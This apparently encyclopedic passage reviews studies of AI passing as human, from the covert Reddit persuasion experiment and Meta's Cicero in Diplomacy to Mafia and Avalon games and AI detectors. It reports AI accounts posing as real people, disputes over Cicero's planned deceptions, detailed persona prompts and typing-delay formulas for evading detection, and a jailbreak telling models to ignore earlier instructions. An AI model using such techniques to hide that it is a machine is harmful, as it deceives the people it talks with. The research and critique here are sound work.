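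In its one sentence about detection, the draft also reports that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments", and presents this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. However, the researchers had not asked the users. According to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of an article from the technology news site 404 Media, Reddit's own spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users without telling the account holder. Users could not have raised concerns about comments that the filters had hidden.

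The forum's volunteer moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers had not asked for permission. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, argued that it had harmed the forum because members might no longer trust that they were arguing with people.

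The researchers built the personal profiles by having a language model guess each user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* printed the prompt, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers replied that they could not have done the study if they had disclosed the AI, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule. They also said they had checked every comment for harm. In a Reddit comment quoted in a magazine report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, they argued that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions". Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they later apologised and said they had acted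 in good faith. They promised not to publish the results and to stop using the data.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the project, saying it yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. A spokesperson later told 404 Media that the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The university said it would make its reviews stricter.

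The researchers' argument that secrecy was necessary explains why they did not tell the people they hoped to persuade, but not why they did not ask the moderators, who could have kept the secret. The moderators would probably have refused, but asking permission means giving people the chance to refuse.

### Warned and unwarned participants

The Reddit users who raised no concerns had not taken part in a Turing test. In a Turing test, researchers collect verdicts and compare them with what guessing would produce, which they can't do for users who gave no verdict. Some users may have suspected a machine without saying so, while others may never have considered the possibility.

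People who have no reason to suspect a machine assume that every account is human. They would accept a crude program as readily as a perfect imitation, as long as neither wrote anything odd enough to make them suspicious. The psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY, for example, were not warned that it might be a program, and Colby's group conceded that it would fail a proper test. Going unnoticed among unsuspecting people therefore does not show that a machine could fool people who are looking for one, though a machine that could do so would probably also go unnoticed.

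Warning people that a machine may be present also changes the conversation, as Colby's group had noticed. People working on a problem together have no reason to ask trick questions if they haven't been warned, so the machine only has to manage ordinary talk about the task.

Some researchers don't warn people that a machine may be in the conversation, and ask them only afterwards to judge who was human. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, hid AI agents in small teams that worked together by group chat. Afterwards, 786 participants made 1,572 judgements about whether their teammates were human, and they did no better than chance. Yet a computer program could separate the machines from the people very accurately by how they had behaved in the conversation, so the participants had missed or misread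 real differences.

This is stronger evidence than the silence on Reddit, because each participant gave verdicts that could be right or wrong. It still isn't a pass in Turing's game, because participants learned there was something to look for only when they could no longer ask questions.

Asking participants whether a machine was present can itself make them suspicious, so these studies also need groups without machines. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), groups of three chatted for ten minutes under the names Kevin, Stuart and Bob, and the participants then marked each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". The experiment in *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) ended with a question about whether any participants had been AI. Both studies included all-human groups, from which researchers can estimate how often people suspect a machine when none is there.

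A warning may make people too suspicious. Schumacher and colleagues point out that the pupils playing DoppelBot expected machines, whereas people online usually assume they are talking to other people. The pupils' high accuracy therefore does not show how many machines they would notice in an ordinary group chat. But the students on Mastodon identified fewer than a quarter of the bots even though they knew some were present, perhaps because their main task was to discuss the news rather than question one another.

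## Tests inside games

In an ordinary Turing test, the players' only task is to find the machine or show that they are human. A game gives them another aim, such as winning a shoot-out, conquering a map or working out which of them is a murderer. Researchers can then measure how often a machine wins as well as how often people fail to recognise it. A machine may do well on one measure and badly on the other, for example if it wins even though everybody has recognised it.

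In social deduction games, such as the party game Mafia, the machine may also have a role to hide. A language model playing a murderer practises role deception by misleading the other players about its part in the game. It practises identity deception only if it also makes people in the game think it is a person. For example, everyone may know that a player called Jackie is a program and still believe that Jackie is innocent. If all the players are machines, they have only their roles to hide.

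### The BotPrize

Philip Hingston, a computer scientist at Edith Cowan University in Australia, held the first BotPrize contest in December 2008 to find out whether bots, programs that control game characters, could pass for people in a shooting game. He chose Unreal Tournament 2004, in which players run around a three-dimensional arena and score a point for each opponent they kill. Killed players return a few seconds later.

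*A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) points out several differences between its contest and Turing's game. All three participants play together, and the judge watches how the others behave instead of questioning them. The human witness tries only to win the match and does nothing to help the judge. Hingston wanted the contest to encourage better bots for commercial games, which people enjoy more when their opponents seem human. He did not treat it as a test of intelligence.

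In the first contest, each of five judges played ten-minute matches against one person and one bot at a time, then rated both on a five-point scale from "not very human-like bot" to "human". To win the main prize, a bot had to convince four of the five judges that it was human. Hingston reports in *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (2010) that no bot convinced more than two judges and that all the humans got better ratings than all the bots. However, only three of the five humans convinced at least four judges that they were human.

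Judges recognised bots partly by their very accurate shooting, so some programmers made their bots aim badly or react slowly on purpose. This made the bots more convincing but less likely to win. Turing had foreseen the same problem with arithmetic, where a computer performing at its full ability would be recognised as a machine.

For the 2010 contest, Hingston made judging part of the game. He gave one weapon two settings, one for shooting bots and one for shooting people. A player who chose the right setting killed the opponent at once and gained ten points, but a player who chose the wrong one died and lost ten. The weapon worked only once on each opponent, and both settings looked and sounded the same so that onlookers couldn't tell which one a player had used.

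If half the opponents are bots, a player who guesses at random gains nothing on average. A player who is right 60 per cent of the time gains an average of two points a shot, twice the value of an ordinary kill, so even a little skill at judging is worth using. But players looking for clues may not play as they normally would. *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* (2021) warns that tests of this kind typically alter the gameplay and may bias the results.

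In 2012 two bots passed the contest's target of 50 per cent. Judges tagged MirrorBot as human 52.2 per cent of the time and UT^2 51.9 per cent, while the next best bot scored 36 per cent. Mihai Polceanu, a Romanian computer scientist, programmed MirrorBot to copy the behaviour of other players. UT^2, from the University of Texas at Austin, replayed recorded human movements, and its aim got worse when it moved fast or shot from a distance.

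Risto Miikkulainen of the Texas team said the result was "not a fluke", according to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* (2012). However, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen's *BotPrize 2012 Champion* shows that the scores rest on only 27 judgements of UT^2 and 23 of MirrorBot. With so few judgements, the true rates could be anywhere from about 32 to 73 per cent.

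The human players scored only 40 per cent on average, so they failed the test that the two bots passed. The six bots averaged 34 per cent, so judges were only slightly more likely to call a person human than to call a bot human. Judges were much better at identifying the three weakest bots, which scored between 16 and 26 per cent. The humans may have scored low partly because they were trying to win and had no reason to make themselves recognisable as human.

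### Cicero in online Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then all move simultaneously. Promises are not binding, but a player needs allies to get far, so much of the skill lies in winning other players' trust and deciding whom to believe.

Cicero, a program that Meta built to play Diplomacy, combined a language model with a separate planning system. The planner predicted what each player would do, based on the board and the messages so far, and chose Cicero's moves. It also chose moves for the player receiving a message that would help Cicero and that the player might accept. The language model then wrote a message to fit both sets of moves, and a series of filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

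Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Cicero played against 82 people, sent 5,277 messages and finished in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4 per cent. That comparison slightly overstates Cicero's advantage, because the scores in each game add up to 100 per cent, so a high score for one player lowers everyone else's. Cicero's average was 1.8 times an equal share, which would be 14.3 per cent.

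The website told users that it had taken part in AI research, but nobody told Cicero's opponents that they were playing against a machine. No message sent during the games showed that any of them suspected this. After one game, a player wrote in the chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread.

Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero "passed as a human player", but, as in the Reddit experiment, nobody asked the people whether they thought it was human. The Diplomacy players had more opportunity and more reason than the Reddit users to notice something odd. Cicero played 40 games with six opponents in each, so the 82 people met it about three times on average, and their success depended on judging it correctly. But they had only five minutes a turn to negotiate with everyone. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure helped to hide Cicero's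 mistakes, and that it also helped that people sometimes make similar ones.

Researchers disagree about whether Cicero was honest. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had designed it to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", although lying is common in Diplomacy. In a 2023 survey of AI deception, Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues argued that Cicero had planned deceptions. They described a game in which Cicero, playing France, arranged with Germany to attack England while promising to protect England.

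The two sides disagree partly because they apply different standards of honesty. Cicero based its messages about the current turn on the moves it was then planning to make. But it revised its plan every time it sent or received a message, and it played the latest version, so it could promise support that it planned to give and withdraw it minutes later. Cicero based its messages about later turns on moves from a model that imitated human players, so a long-term promise did not have to reflect any plan of its own.

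The filters also affected Cicero's honesty. One blocked messages that would have harmed Cicero's position by revealing its plans, so Cicero could keep quiet about an attack. Another was meant to catch messages that contradicted the plan, but caught only 65 per cent of them in a small test. Meta's claim is therefore most defensible if honesty means that a message matches the sender's plan when it is sent, and much weaker if honesty includes keeping promises and not misleading an ally through silence.

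### Mafia with one machine

Everyone in Diplomacy knows which country each player controls, but most players in Mafia do not know who is on their side. Dimitry Davidoff invented Mafia, also called Werewolf, in 1986. A few players are the mafia and know one another. The rest are bystanders, who know only their own role. By day, all the players discuss who the mafia might be and vote one person out. By night, the mafia secretly agree on a bystander to kill. The bystanders win by voting out all the mafia, and the mafia win when they outnumber the bystanders.

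Suppose seven people play, and Ana and Ben are the mafia. On the first day, Dan asks Ana why she is so quiet. She replies that Carla has hardly spoken either, Ben agrees, and enough of the others join them to vote Carla out. Carla was a bystander, so four bystanders remain. That night, Ana and Ben kill Dan because he suspected Ana.

In the morning, the three surviving bystanders can ask who benefited from Dan's death and who spoke against Carla. If they vote out another bystander, the mafia will kill one more that night and win, outnumbering the last bystander two to one. If they vote out Ana, Ben will have to survive the next vote alone.

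In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) put one language model into each of 21 Mafia games. Sixty-four people took part, playing an average of 2.25 games each and getting a new name every time. The games had 7 to 12 players, including the model. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, which is from the same family as the one Jones and Bergen used but has about a fiftieth as many parameters. It decided when to speak as well as what to write. The researchers told everyone that one player was a machine but not which one, and after each game they asked the people to identify it.

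Players correctly named the model 59.6 per cent of the time, about four times the rate expected from guessing, which was about 15 per cent in games that averaged 7.86 players. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless consider 59.6 per cent low and conclude that the players struggled.

Under the same bell-curve assumptions as for d′, someone who can pick one machine out of about seven suspects 59.6 per cent of the time should be right in about 86 per cent of three-party tests. The model's win rate would then be about 14 per cent, lower than the 23 per cent that ELIZA achieved with Jones and Bergen's interrogators. The comparison is rough because Mafia players had a game to think about, which should have made the model harder to spot, but they also learned which player was the model after each game, which could have helped them in the next one.

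The model also won about as often as the people did, but this is weak evidence of its skill because a player wins whenever the team does, even if that player contributed nothing. If the software assigned roles at random, the model would have been in the mafia in only about five of the 21 games, too few to show whether it was good at deceiving others about its role.

In the Mafia experiment, recognising the machine did not help a player decide how to vote. The bystanders were trying to remove the mafia, and someone who knew which player was the model still had to work out whether it was a bystander. The survey therefore measured identity deception separately from success in the game. In DoppelBot, by contrast, every correct vote was a vote against a machine.

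### Avalon with hidden teammates

Avalon replaces Mafia's killings with quests. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) uses a six-player version with four Good players and two Evil players, who know each other's identities. In each round, the players propose a party to go on a quest and vote on whether to send it. The members of an approved party then vote in secret, and a single vote to fail makes the quest fail. Good wins after three successful quests and Evil after three failures.

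Players can work out some roles by logic. Suppose two of five players are Evil. Alice and Bob go on a quest that fails, and Carol and Dave go on another that also fails. Each pair must include an Evil player, and there are only two, so Eve, the fifth player, must be Good. Rahimirad and colleagues found that two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, could not solve this puzzle.

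Their program, GRAIL, uses a separate system for such reasoning. This system estimates how likely each player is to be Evil, based on the parties, votes and results. The researchers trained it on records of more than 100,000 games. A language model reads the chat, indicates whether each estimate should be higher or lower, and writes GRAIL's messages.

To test GRAIL against people, the researchers recruited 44 students without telling them that machines would be playing. In a typical game, two students played Evil and one played Good, alongside three agents. Two such games ran at once in the same computer lab, so the students could see six people at computers and would assume they were all in one game. The software also delayed the agents' messages to imitate typing.

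The Good team won 67 per cent of its 15 games with GRAIL and 27 per cent of another 15 with o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The difference is just short of statistical significance (p = .054). With only 15 games, GRAIL's true win rate could be anywhere from about 38 to 88 per cent. No game had six human players, so the experiment does not show whether three more students would have done as well as the three agents.

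GRAIL played only on the Good side, so it had to hide that it was a machine but had no guilty role to conceal. The arrangement of the lab helped considerably to disguise it. Some students still realised that they were not talking only to people, and Rahimirad and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' repetitive messages made them easy to detect. GRAIL's wins therefore show that a machine can help a team find liars, but not that it can pass as a person.

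### Games played only by models

Games without human players are cheap to run, and researchers can repeat them thousands of times. In 2023 Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues had language models play Werewolf, and Jonathan Light and colleagues built a test around Avalon. Eckhaus and colleagues point out that the models in these early experiments took turns speaking in a fixed or random order.

The result of a full game of Mafia depends on many conversations, votes and killings, so it is hard to say why one side won. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces the game to a single confrontation. Its version, Mini-Mafia, has four players: a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors each get two chances to speak and then vote in secret. The detective and the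 mafioso usually accuse each other, which leaves the decision to the remaining villager.

Costa and Vicente model the mafioso's probability of winning, p, with the formula

logit(p) = v × (m − d).

In this formula, m measures how well the mafioso deceives, d measures how well the detective discloses the truth, and v measures how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). If the mafioso and the detective are equally good, or if the villager ignores what they say, the formula gives each side an even chance.

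In the experiment, the mafioso won 35 per cent of all games. With an average villager (v = 1), this corresponds to a detective who is 0.6 ahead of the mafioso. If the villager were twice as sensitive to the difference, the mafioso would win 23 per cent of the time.

Ten models played 14,000 games. Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, voting correctly 85.7 per cent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. In one game, the detective immediately said it had investigated Bob and found that he was the mafioso. Bob called the claim suspiciously convenient. Claude Sonnet 4, playing the villager, wrote that it was leaning towards believing the detective but then voted against the detective, so the mafia won.

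The models also differed in how they played the detective. GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round of discussion 99.8 per cent of the time, but in 69.9 per cent of its games Llama-3.1-8B never revealed that it was the detective. A mafioso has little to lie about when the detective stays hidden. Detectives also won about seven percentage points more often when they spoke last.

To check the formula, Costa and Vicente used it to predict the results of combinations of models that they had left out when estimating the scores. Its squared error was 76.6 per cent lower than that of a constant forecast of 50 per cent. Most of that reduction could be had just by knowing how often the mafioso won overall, since a constant forecast of that rate, 35 per cent, would have cut the error by about 68 per cent. The formula is useful mainly because it separates a mafioso's skill from the other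 players' failings. The rankings will soon be out of date, since none of the ten models is newer than 2025.

### Comparing liars through an AI detector

Mini-Mafia compares models only with one another. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) tried to compare a model with people without having them play together. They ran 35 Mafia games in which GPT-4o played all ten characters, two of them mafia. For comparison, they took 28 games from an existing collection of text games played by American online workers.

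The judge was another language model, GPT-4-Turbo. It read each game up to the end of a given day, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and named the two players it thought were the mafia. Kao and colleagues reasoned that the harder the mafia were to identify, the better they must have deceived. The table shows how often the judge named at least one mafia player.

| Transcript read up to | GPT-4o games | Human games |
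|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| Expected from guessing | 38% | 40% |

Averaged over all the transcripts, the detector succeeded 52 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and 59 per cent with people. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people, and say the result held regardless of the day. On the fourth day, however, the detector succeeded more often with GPT-4o than with people, though only 17 games lasted that long.

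The difference on the other days may also be due to chance. The averages count the same games several times, because a game that lasted three days supplied three transcripts. The second day gives a fairer comparison, since it includes each of the 63 games once. The gap that day was six points, with a margin of error of about 25 points either way. Guessing is also slightly easier in the human games, which had fewer players on average, and this accounts for more than two points of the overall gap.

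### Better lying or less informative talk

Even if GPT-4o's mafia really are harder for the detector to identify, they may not be better liars. The detector depends on differences between the mafia and the bystanders, so it will fail if the mafia lie well or if the bystanders say only things that a guilty player would also say.

One of the detector's explanations suggests that GPT-4o's bystanders had this problem. The detector accused two players, Elliot and River, of repeatedly discussing "subtle cues and strategic behaviors". River was in the mafia, but Elliot was innocent. Kao and colleagues take such mistakes as a sign of skilful deception. But the mistakes could equally mean that all ten copies of GPT-4o talked in much the same way, in which case the mafia could blend in without lying well.

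An average GPT-4o game contained nearly 30,000 words and an average human game only about 430, yet the detector was more accurate on the human games on each of the first three days. If the difference is real, people revealed more in far fewer words. The detector may also have lost track of important details in the longer transcripts. Kao and colleagues reply that its accuracy rose as it read more days, but later days also add votes and killings, which are useful clues regardless of message length.

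The human players may not have been a demanding standard either. They wrote about six words per message, and Kao and colleagues discarded 16 of the original 44 games because people failed to vote or had technical problems. Such players might lie less carefully than people who chose to play for fun.

In terms of Mini-Mafia's formula, using the same detector for every game keeps the judge constant, as using the same villager would. But moving from human games to GPT-4o games changes both the liars and the honest players, so a lower detection rate could come from a higher m, a lower d or both.

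Rahimirad and colleagues concluded the opposite, that people are better at deception than language models, because GRAIL's estimates of who was Evil were less certain when people played Evil than when models did. Their win rates do not clearly support this. GRAIL's side won 67 per cent of its games against Evil students, but 45 per cent of 20 games against ReCon, a 2023 Avalon program run here on the newer GPT-4.1. The Good teams also differed, because one student played on GRAIL's side in the human games, and both sets of games were small.

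A fairer test would run separate games with human mafia and GPT-4o mafia, use the same kind of bystanders in both, and give the transcripts to the same detector. If GPT-4o were still harder to find among human bystanders, uninformative bystanders could not explain the result. The test would also have to hide from the detector which player was a machine, because one GPT-4o player writing 110 words at a time among people writing six would be obvious whatever its role.

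## How machines blend in and how judges catch them

Designers who want a machine to pass as a person have to control the length, tone and timing of its messages as well as their content. They do this partly with instructions in plain English and partly with ordinary software that decides when a message appears.

### The persona prompt

Jones and Bergen published the full prompt with which GPT-4.5 achieved a win rate of 73 per cent. They told the model to play a 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, is "a bit nerdy and introverted" and doesn't try very hard to seem human. The character has little general knowledge and doesn't pretend to have more.

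The prompt then sets style rules. Most replies should have fewer than five words, messages should never end in a full stop, and contractions should drop their apostrophes. The model may use slang such as "fr" (for real) and "ngl" (not gonna lie), but not every other word, and it should sometimes ask a question back.

These traits counteract the habits of an AI assistant, which normally writes complete, well-punctuated and well-informed answers. Shyness also excuses short replies, which contain fewer clues. The limit on slang matters because too much of it can make a judge suspicious. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), students read transcripts of Turing tests, and many came to regard misused slang and excessive informality as signs of a machine.

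The rest of the prompt gives the same kind of background as the plain prompt, including what the screen looks like and the current hit songs. For each game, the software added a common American first name, a city, the languages spoken there and the local time. In the online workers' games, it favoured cities where people were likely to be awake. Because a person could look up the weather, the model was to make an educated guess if the interrogator asked about it.

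The experiment does not show whether the character or the rules of style did more to convince interrogators.

### Typing delays and the choice of when to speak

A language model can write a short reply faster than anyone can type it, so Jones and Bergen's software held each message back. The delay in seconds was roughly

1 + 0.3 × (characters in the reply) + 0.03 × (characters in the message it answers) + thinking time.

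The second term imitates typing at about 40 words a minute, and the third imitates reading. Both rates and the thinking time vary slightly at random. A 20-character reply to a 40-character question would take 1 + 6 + 1.2 = 8.2 seconds, plus the thinking time. The software displayed a typing animation two to five seconds into each wait for both human and machine witnesses, so the animation didn't help the interrogator tell them apart.

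In a group chat, the machine also has to decide whether to speak. Eckhaus and colleagues divided their Mafia agent into a scheduler and a generator. The scheduler is a language model that reads the chat so far, with the time of each message, and can answer only "wait" or "send". If it answers "send", the generator, which is the same model with a different prompt, writes a message. The software then waits one second for each word before posting the message. The agent does not revise its message if other players write more in the meantime, so it may reply to something the group has already moved on from, as people in busy chats also do.

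The scheduler's instructions depend on how much the agent has already said. If n players remain, an equal share of the messages is 1/n. Below that share, the agent gets a prompt to be as talkative as the others, and above it, a prompt to let them have their turn. In one game, the agent, playing a character called Jackie, announced twice within half a minute that it was still thinking. Another player pointed out that they had only just started. Jackie had by then written two of the 11 messages, more than an equal share, so the software switched to the quieter instructions.

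The agent averaged 4.3 messages per day of the game, and people averaged 4.5. The rule nearly guarantees this match, so the match is weak evidence of the model's own judgement. Staying close to the average is still sensible in Mafia, where the group most often voted out the player who talked most. After learning which player was the machine, people rated its timing 3.2 out of 5 and its overall resemblance to a human 2.6.

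### Copying one person's style

Each machine in DoppelBot has to sound like a particular pupil. Schumacher and colleagues divided this task into three steps, each with its own prompt for GPT-4o-mini.

1. **Deciding.** Whenever a new message appears, the model decides whether to reply and gives a reason, for example that somebody has accused it or claimed its name.
2. **Drafting.** The model uses that reason, the conversation and the pupil's personal details to write a reply of one to ten words.
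3. **Restyling.** The model rewrites the draft to match the capitals, spelling and punctuation in the pupil's own earlier messages. If it has few messages to work from, it defaults to lower case, no punctuation and the occasional typing error.

In the researchers' example, the draft "No, I am the real Carlos" becomes "nah fam its me fr fr". The method can also reproduce small quirks. After one pupil wrote the name Lebron with extra n's, the machine used the same number of them.

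But the machines also exaggerated. Pupils noticed one that kept saying it wanted to be a vet, and others that mentioned their hobbies unprompted. A real pupil has no need to keep mentioning facts from the form, but the machines did so because they had little other information about the pupils they were imitating. One pupil objected to the word "fam", which appears in the researchers' example, because nobody had said it "in like three years".

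### The traces that remain

Even with these precautions, the machines wrote longer messages than people did in all three of the group experiments below.

| Experiment | Average message, people | Average message, machines | Number of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 4.2 words | 10.7 words | About equal |
| TuringHotel | 5.3 words | More than three times as long | Machines wrote about 3.5 times as many |
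| DoppelBot | 9 characters | 33 characters | Machines wrote about half as many |

The Mafia agent wrote long messages despite repeated instructions in its prompt to keep them very short. It repeated itself about once a game, compared with 0.4 times for the average person, and used twice as many different words.

Eckhaus and colleagues also tested whether a computer could separate the agent's messages from the people's. They converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its content and trained a simple classifier on the lists. It achieved an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines its precision (how often a flagged message is really the machine's) with its recall (how many of the machine's messages it flags):

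F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A classifier that finds 98 of the machine's 100 messages and wrongly flags two messages written by people has an F1 score of 0.98. The score falls towards zero if either precision or recall does.

The result may overstate how distinctive the agent's messages were. F1 depends on which kind of message counts as the target, which Eckhaus and colleagues do not specify. The machine wrote only about one message in 12, so a classifier that attributed every message to people would score 0.96 if people's messages were the target, but zero if the machine's were. The researchers also don't mention testing the classifier on messages it had not seen in training. With about a thousand numbers in each list and only 211 messages from the machine, the classifier could have fitted accidental details.

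In TuringHotel, people made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the machines. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-14B, misspelled words nearly as often as people did, and human judges were least accurate against it (64 per cent, compared with 74 per cent against the model they recognised best). With only four models, the link could be a coincidence. Another model's messages were about twice as long as the rest, but this seems to have helped the judges little, as they were not much better at recognising it.

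However, TuringHotel did little to help its machines blend in. Di Maio and colleagues deliberately kept the prompts generic, and the examples they published all begin by telling the model that it is an AI assistant. One adds only that it is lazy. Another describes a 62-year-old librarian who writes formally and supplies timelines and references, which is an odd fit for a three-minute chat. The traces in TuringHotel therefore show how these models write by default more than which traces would remain after a careful designer tried to hide them.

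### What interrogators ask

Jones and Bergen used GPT-4o to sort the interrogators' questions into types, and a single game could include several types. Interrogators made small talk about the witness's day or personal details in 61 per cent of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19 per cent of games, tested awareness of the surroundings, such as the weather or the screen, in 13 per cent, and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent.

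Interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or when they tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a language model abandon its instructions. A common jailbreak tells the model to ignore all earlier instructions. These approaches were not the most popular. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least effective. The prompt had prepared the models for weather questions, and their training text contains many descriptions of human experiences.

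These figures do not prove that jailbreaks would help everyone, because few interrogators tried them and those who did may have been better judges anyway. To find out, researchers would have to assign strategies to interrogators at random. Jones and Bergen suggest studying whether people can learn the more effective strategies.

When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27 per cent) or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Many gave only a gut feeling. Verdicts were most often correct when interrogators cited how directly a witness handled questions or whether the witness lacked knowledge that an AI would have. One interrogator chose a witness because an error made it "feel more human".

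Ignorance is a useful sign of a human only as long as the machines display broad knowledge. A designer can make a machine seem ignorant, and the persona prompt already does this by giving the character little general knowledge. The interrogators' accuracy figures also combine all six machines, including ELIZA, so a strategy may look effective because it exposes the weak ones.

When interrogators faced GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, their more confident verdicts were less likely to be right. One interrogator, 87 per cent confident, wrote that witness A had "human vibes" and witness B had "human imitation vibes", but witness B was the human. Others judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude, sarcastic or unhelpful, which they did not expect of an AI. These interrogators seem to have been looking for the witness that least resembled a modern assistant.

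### Questions about the room and coordinated votes

Middle-school pupils playing DoppelBot discovered a better kind of question, one that relied on information the machines lacked. One asked, "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" Everyone in the room could see the answer, but the machines had only the chat text and the details on the pupils' forms. Another asked for a full surname because the form had not supplied one. A third asked how many people were in the chat. The machine answered six, but the pupils knew that only three of the six players were people.

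Questions like these work however well the machine writes, because they depend on information it does not have. They also avoid the need to judge style, which led some pupils on the first day to vote out classmates whose spelling and grammar seemed too good for a child.

Schumacher and colleagues sorted the messages from both days by purpose. Messages that used information unavailable to the machines rose from 3 per cent of the total on the first day to 15 per cent on the second. Messages that coordinated votes rose from 13 to 24 per cent, and random or chaotic messages fell from 38 to 9 per cent.

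An interrogator in a three-party test could also ask a witness about a shared room, but has nobody to coordinate a vote with. In DoppelBot, a pupil who has identified a machine still needs a majority to remove it. One pupil told the others not to answer questions, presumably because the machines were usually first to answer each round's opening question. This plan could fail, since the machines could read the same message and keep quiet too.

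The pupils' accuracy also rose on the second day, which fits the idea that the new tactics helped. But the researchers did not compare pupils who used these tactics with pupils who did not.

### AI judges in 2024

In 1996 Stuart Watt proposed the inverted Turing test, in which a machine is the judge, to find out whether a machine attributes minds to others as people do. The machine passes if it catches the same machines that human judges catch and misses the same ones they miss.

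Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 109 students 500 transcripts from Jones and Bergen's public two-party game of 2023. Half the witnesses in the transcripts were human. Rathi and colleagues called the students' task a displaced test, in which people read an interrogation that somebody else conducted.

| Judge | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Original interrogators | 65% |
| Students reading transcripts | 49% |
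| GPT-4 | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31% |

Both models did worse than chance, which means that they detected real differences between the witnesses but interpreted them backwards. GPT-4 judged the real people to be human 35 per cent of the time, and the most successful GPT-4 witness 71 per cent of the time. The students made the same mistake with that witness, judging it human 78 per cent of the time and the real people 58 per cent. Both models still identified ELIZA as a machine every time.

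GPT-4 improved to 58 per cent when it read 50 transcripts one after another and could refer back to its earlier verdicts, although nobody told it which verdicts were right. The improvement could be due to luck, because this was a single short run.

Rathi and colleagues also tried two statistical detectors. The first uses a language model to measure how probable the words of a text are, because machine-written text tends to be more probable than human writing. The second, called curvature, changes a few words and measures how far the probability falls. If a machine chose the original words for their high probability, most changes will lower it. Curvature classified 69 per cent of the transcripts correctly, slightly more than the original interrogators did. But the researchers chose the cutoff that worked best on those same transcripts, so the method would probably do worse on new ones.

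### Inverse Turing Bench

Newer models are much better judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party experiment with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa. Each judge read both conversations in a pair and picked the one it thought had the human witness. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 76 per cent. An old version of GPT-4 still did no better than chance.

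Most of the new models' advantage disappeared when the machine had a persona prompt. The table compares the new models' verdicts with the original interrogators' verdicts on the same pairs.

| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Original interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The percentages imply that 271 of the pairs involved a persona and that both models scored slightly above chance even on those pairs. The humans had five minutes to think of questions and judge the answers. The models could read the finished conversations without a time limit, but they could not ask questions.

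Training may also have helped the judge models. Hager and colleagues point out that the best judges are newer than the witnesses and may have learned from text produced by the witnesses' models. Jones and Bergen also put their transcripts online in 2025, so a later model could have seen the conversations themselves in training. Memorization is unlikely to explain the scores, though, because a model that remembered the answers should also have done well on the persona games.

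The most accurate judge was GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text. It was right 89 per cent of the time when given only the witnesses' messages, and the persona prompt made little difference. The prompt changes a model's vocabulary, punctuation and attitude, but apparently leaves other regularities that a program can measure and a reader doesn't notice. DetectGPT, an older curvature-based detector, did no better than chance on the same pairs, so not all statistical detectors work this well.

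GPTZero was right only 59 per cent of the time against ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised in every game. ELIZA's sentences are scripted, so there is no reason to expect them to show the statistical patterns of a language model, but a judge that follows the conversation can see at once that ELIZA doesn't understand it.

Choosing between two conversations is also easier than judging one. When GPTZero had to label each witness separately, its accuracy was 77 per cent. An online forum using it to check individual accounts would face this harder task.

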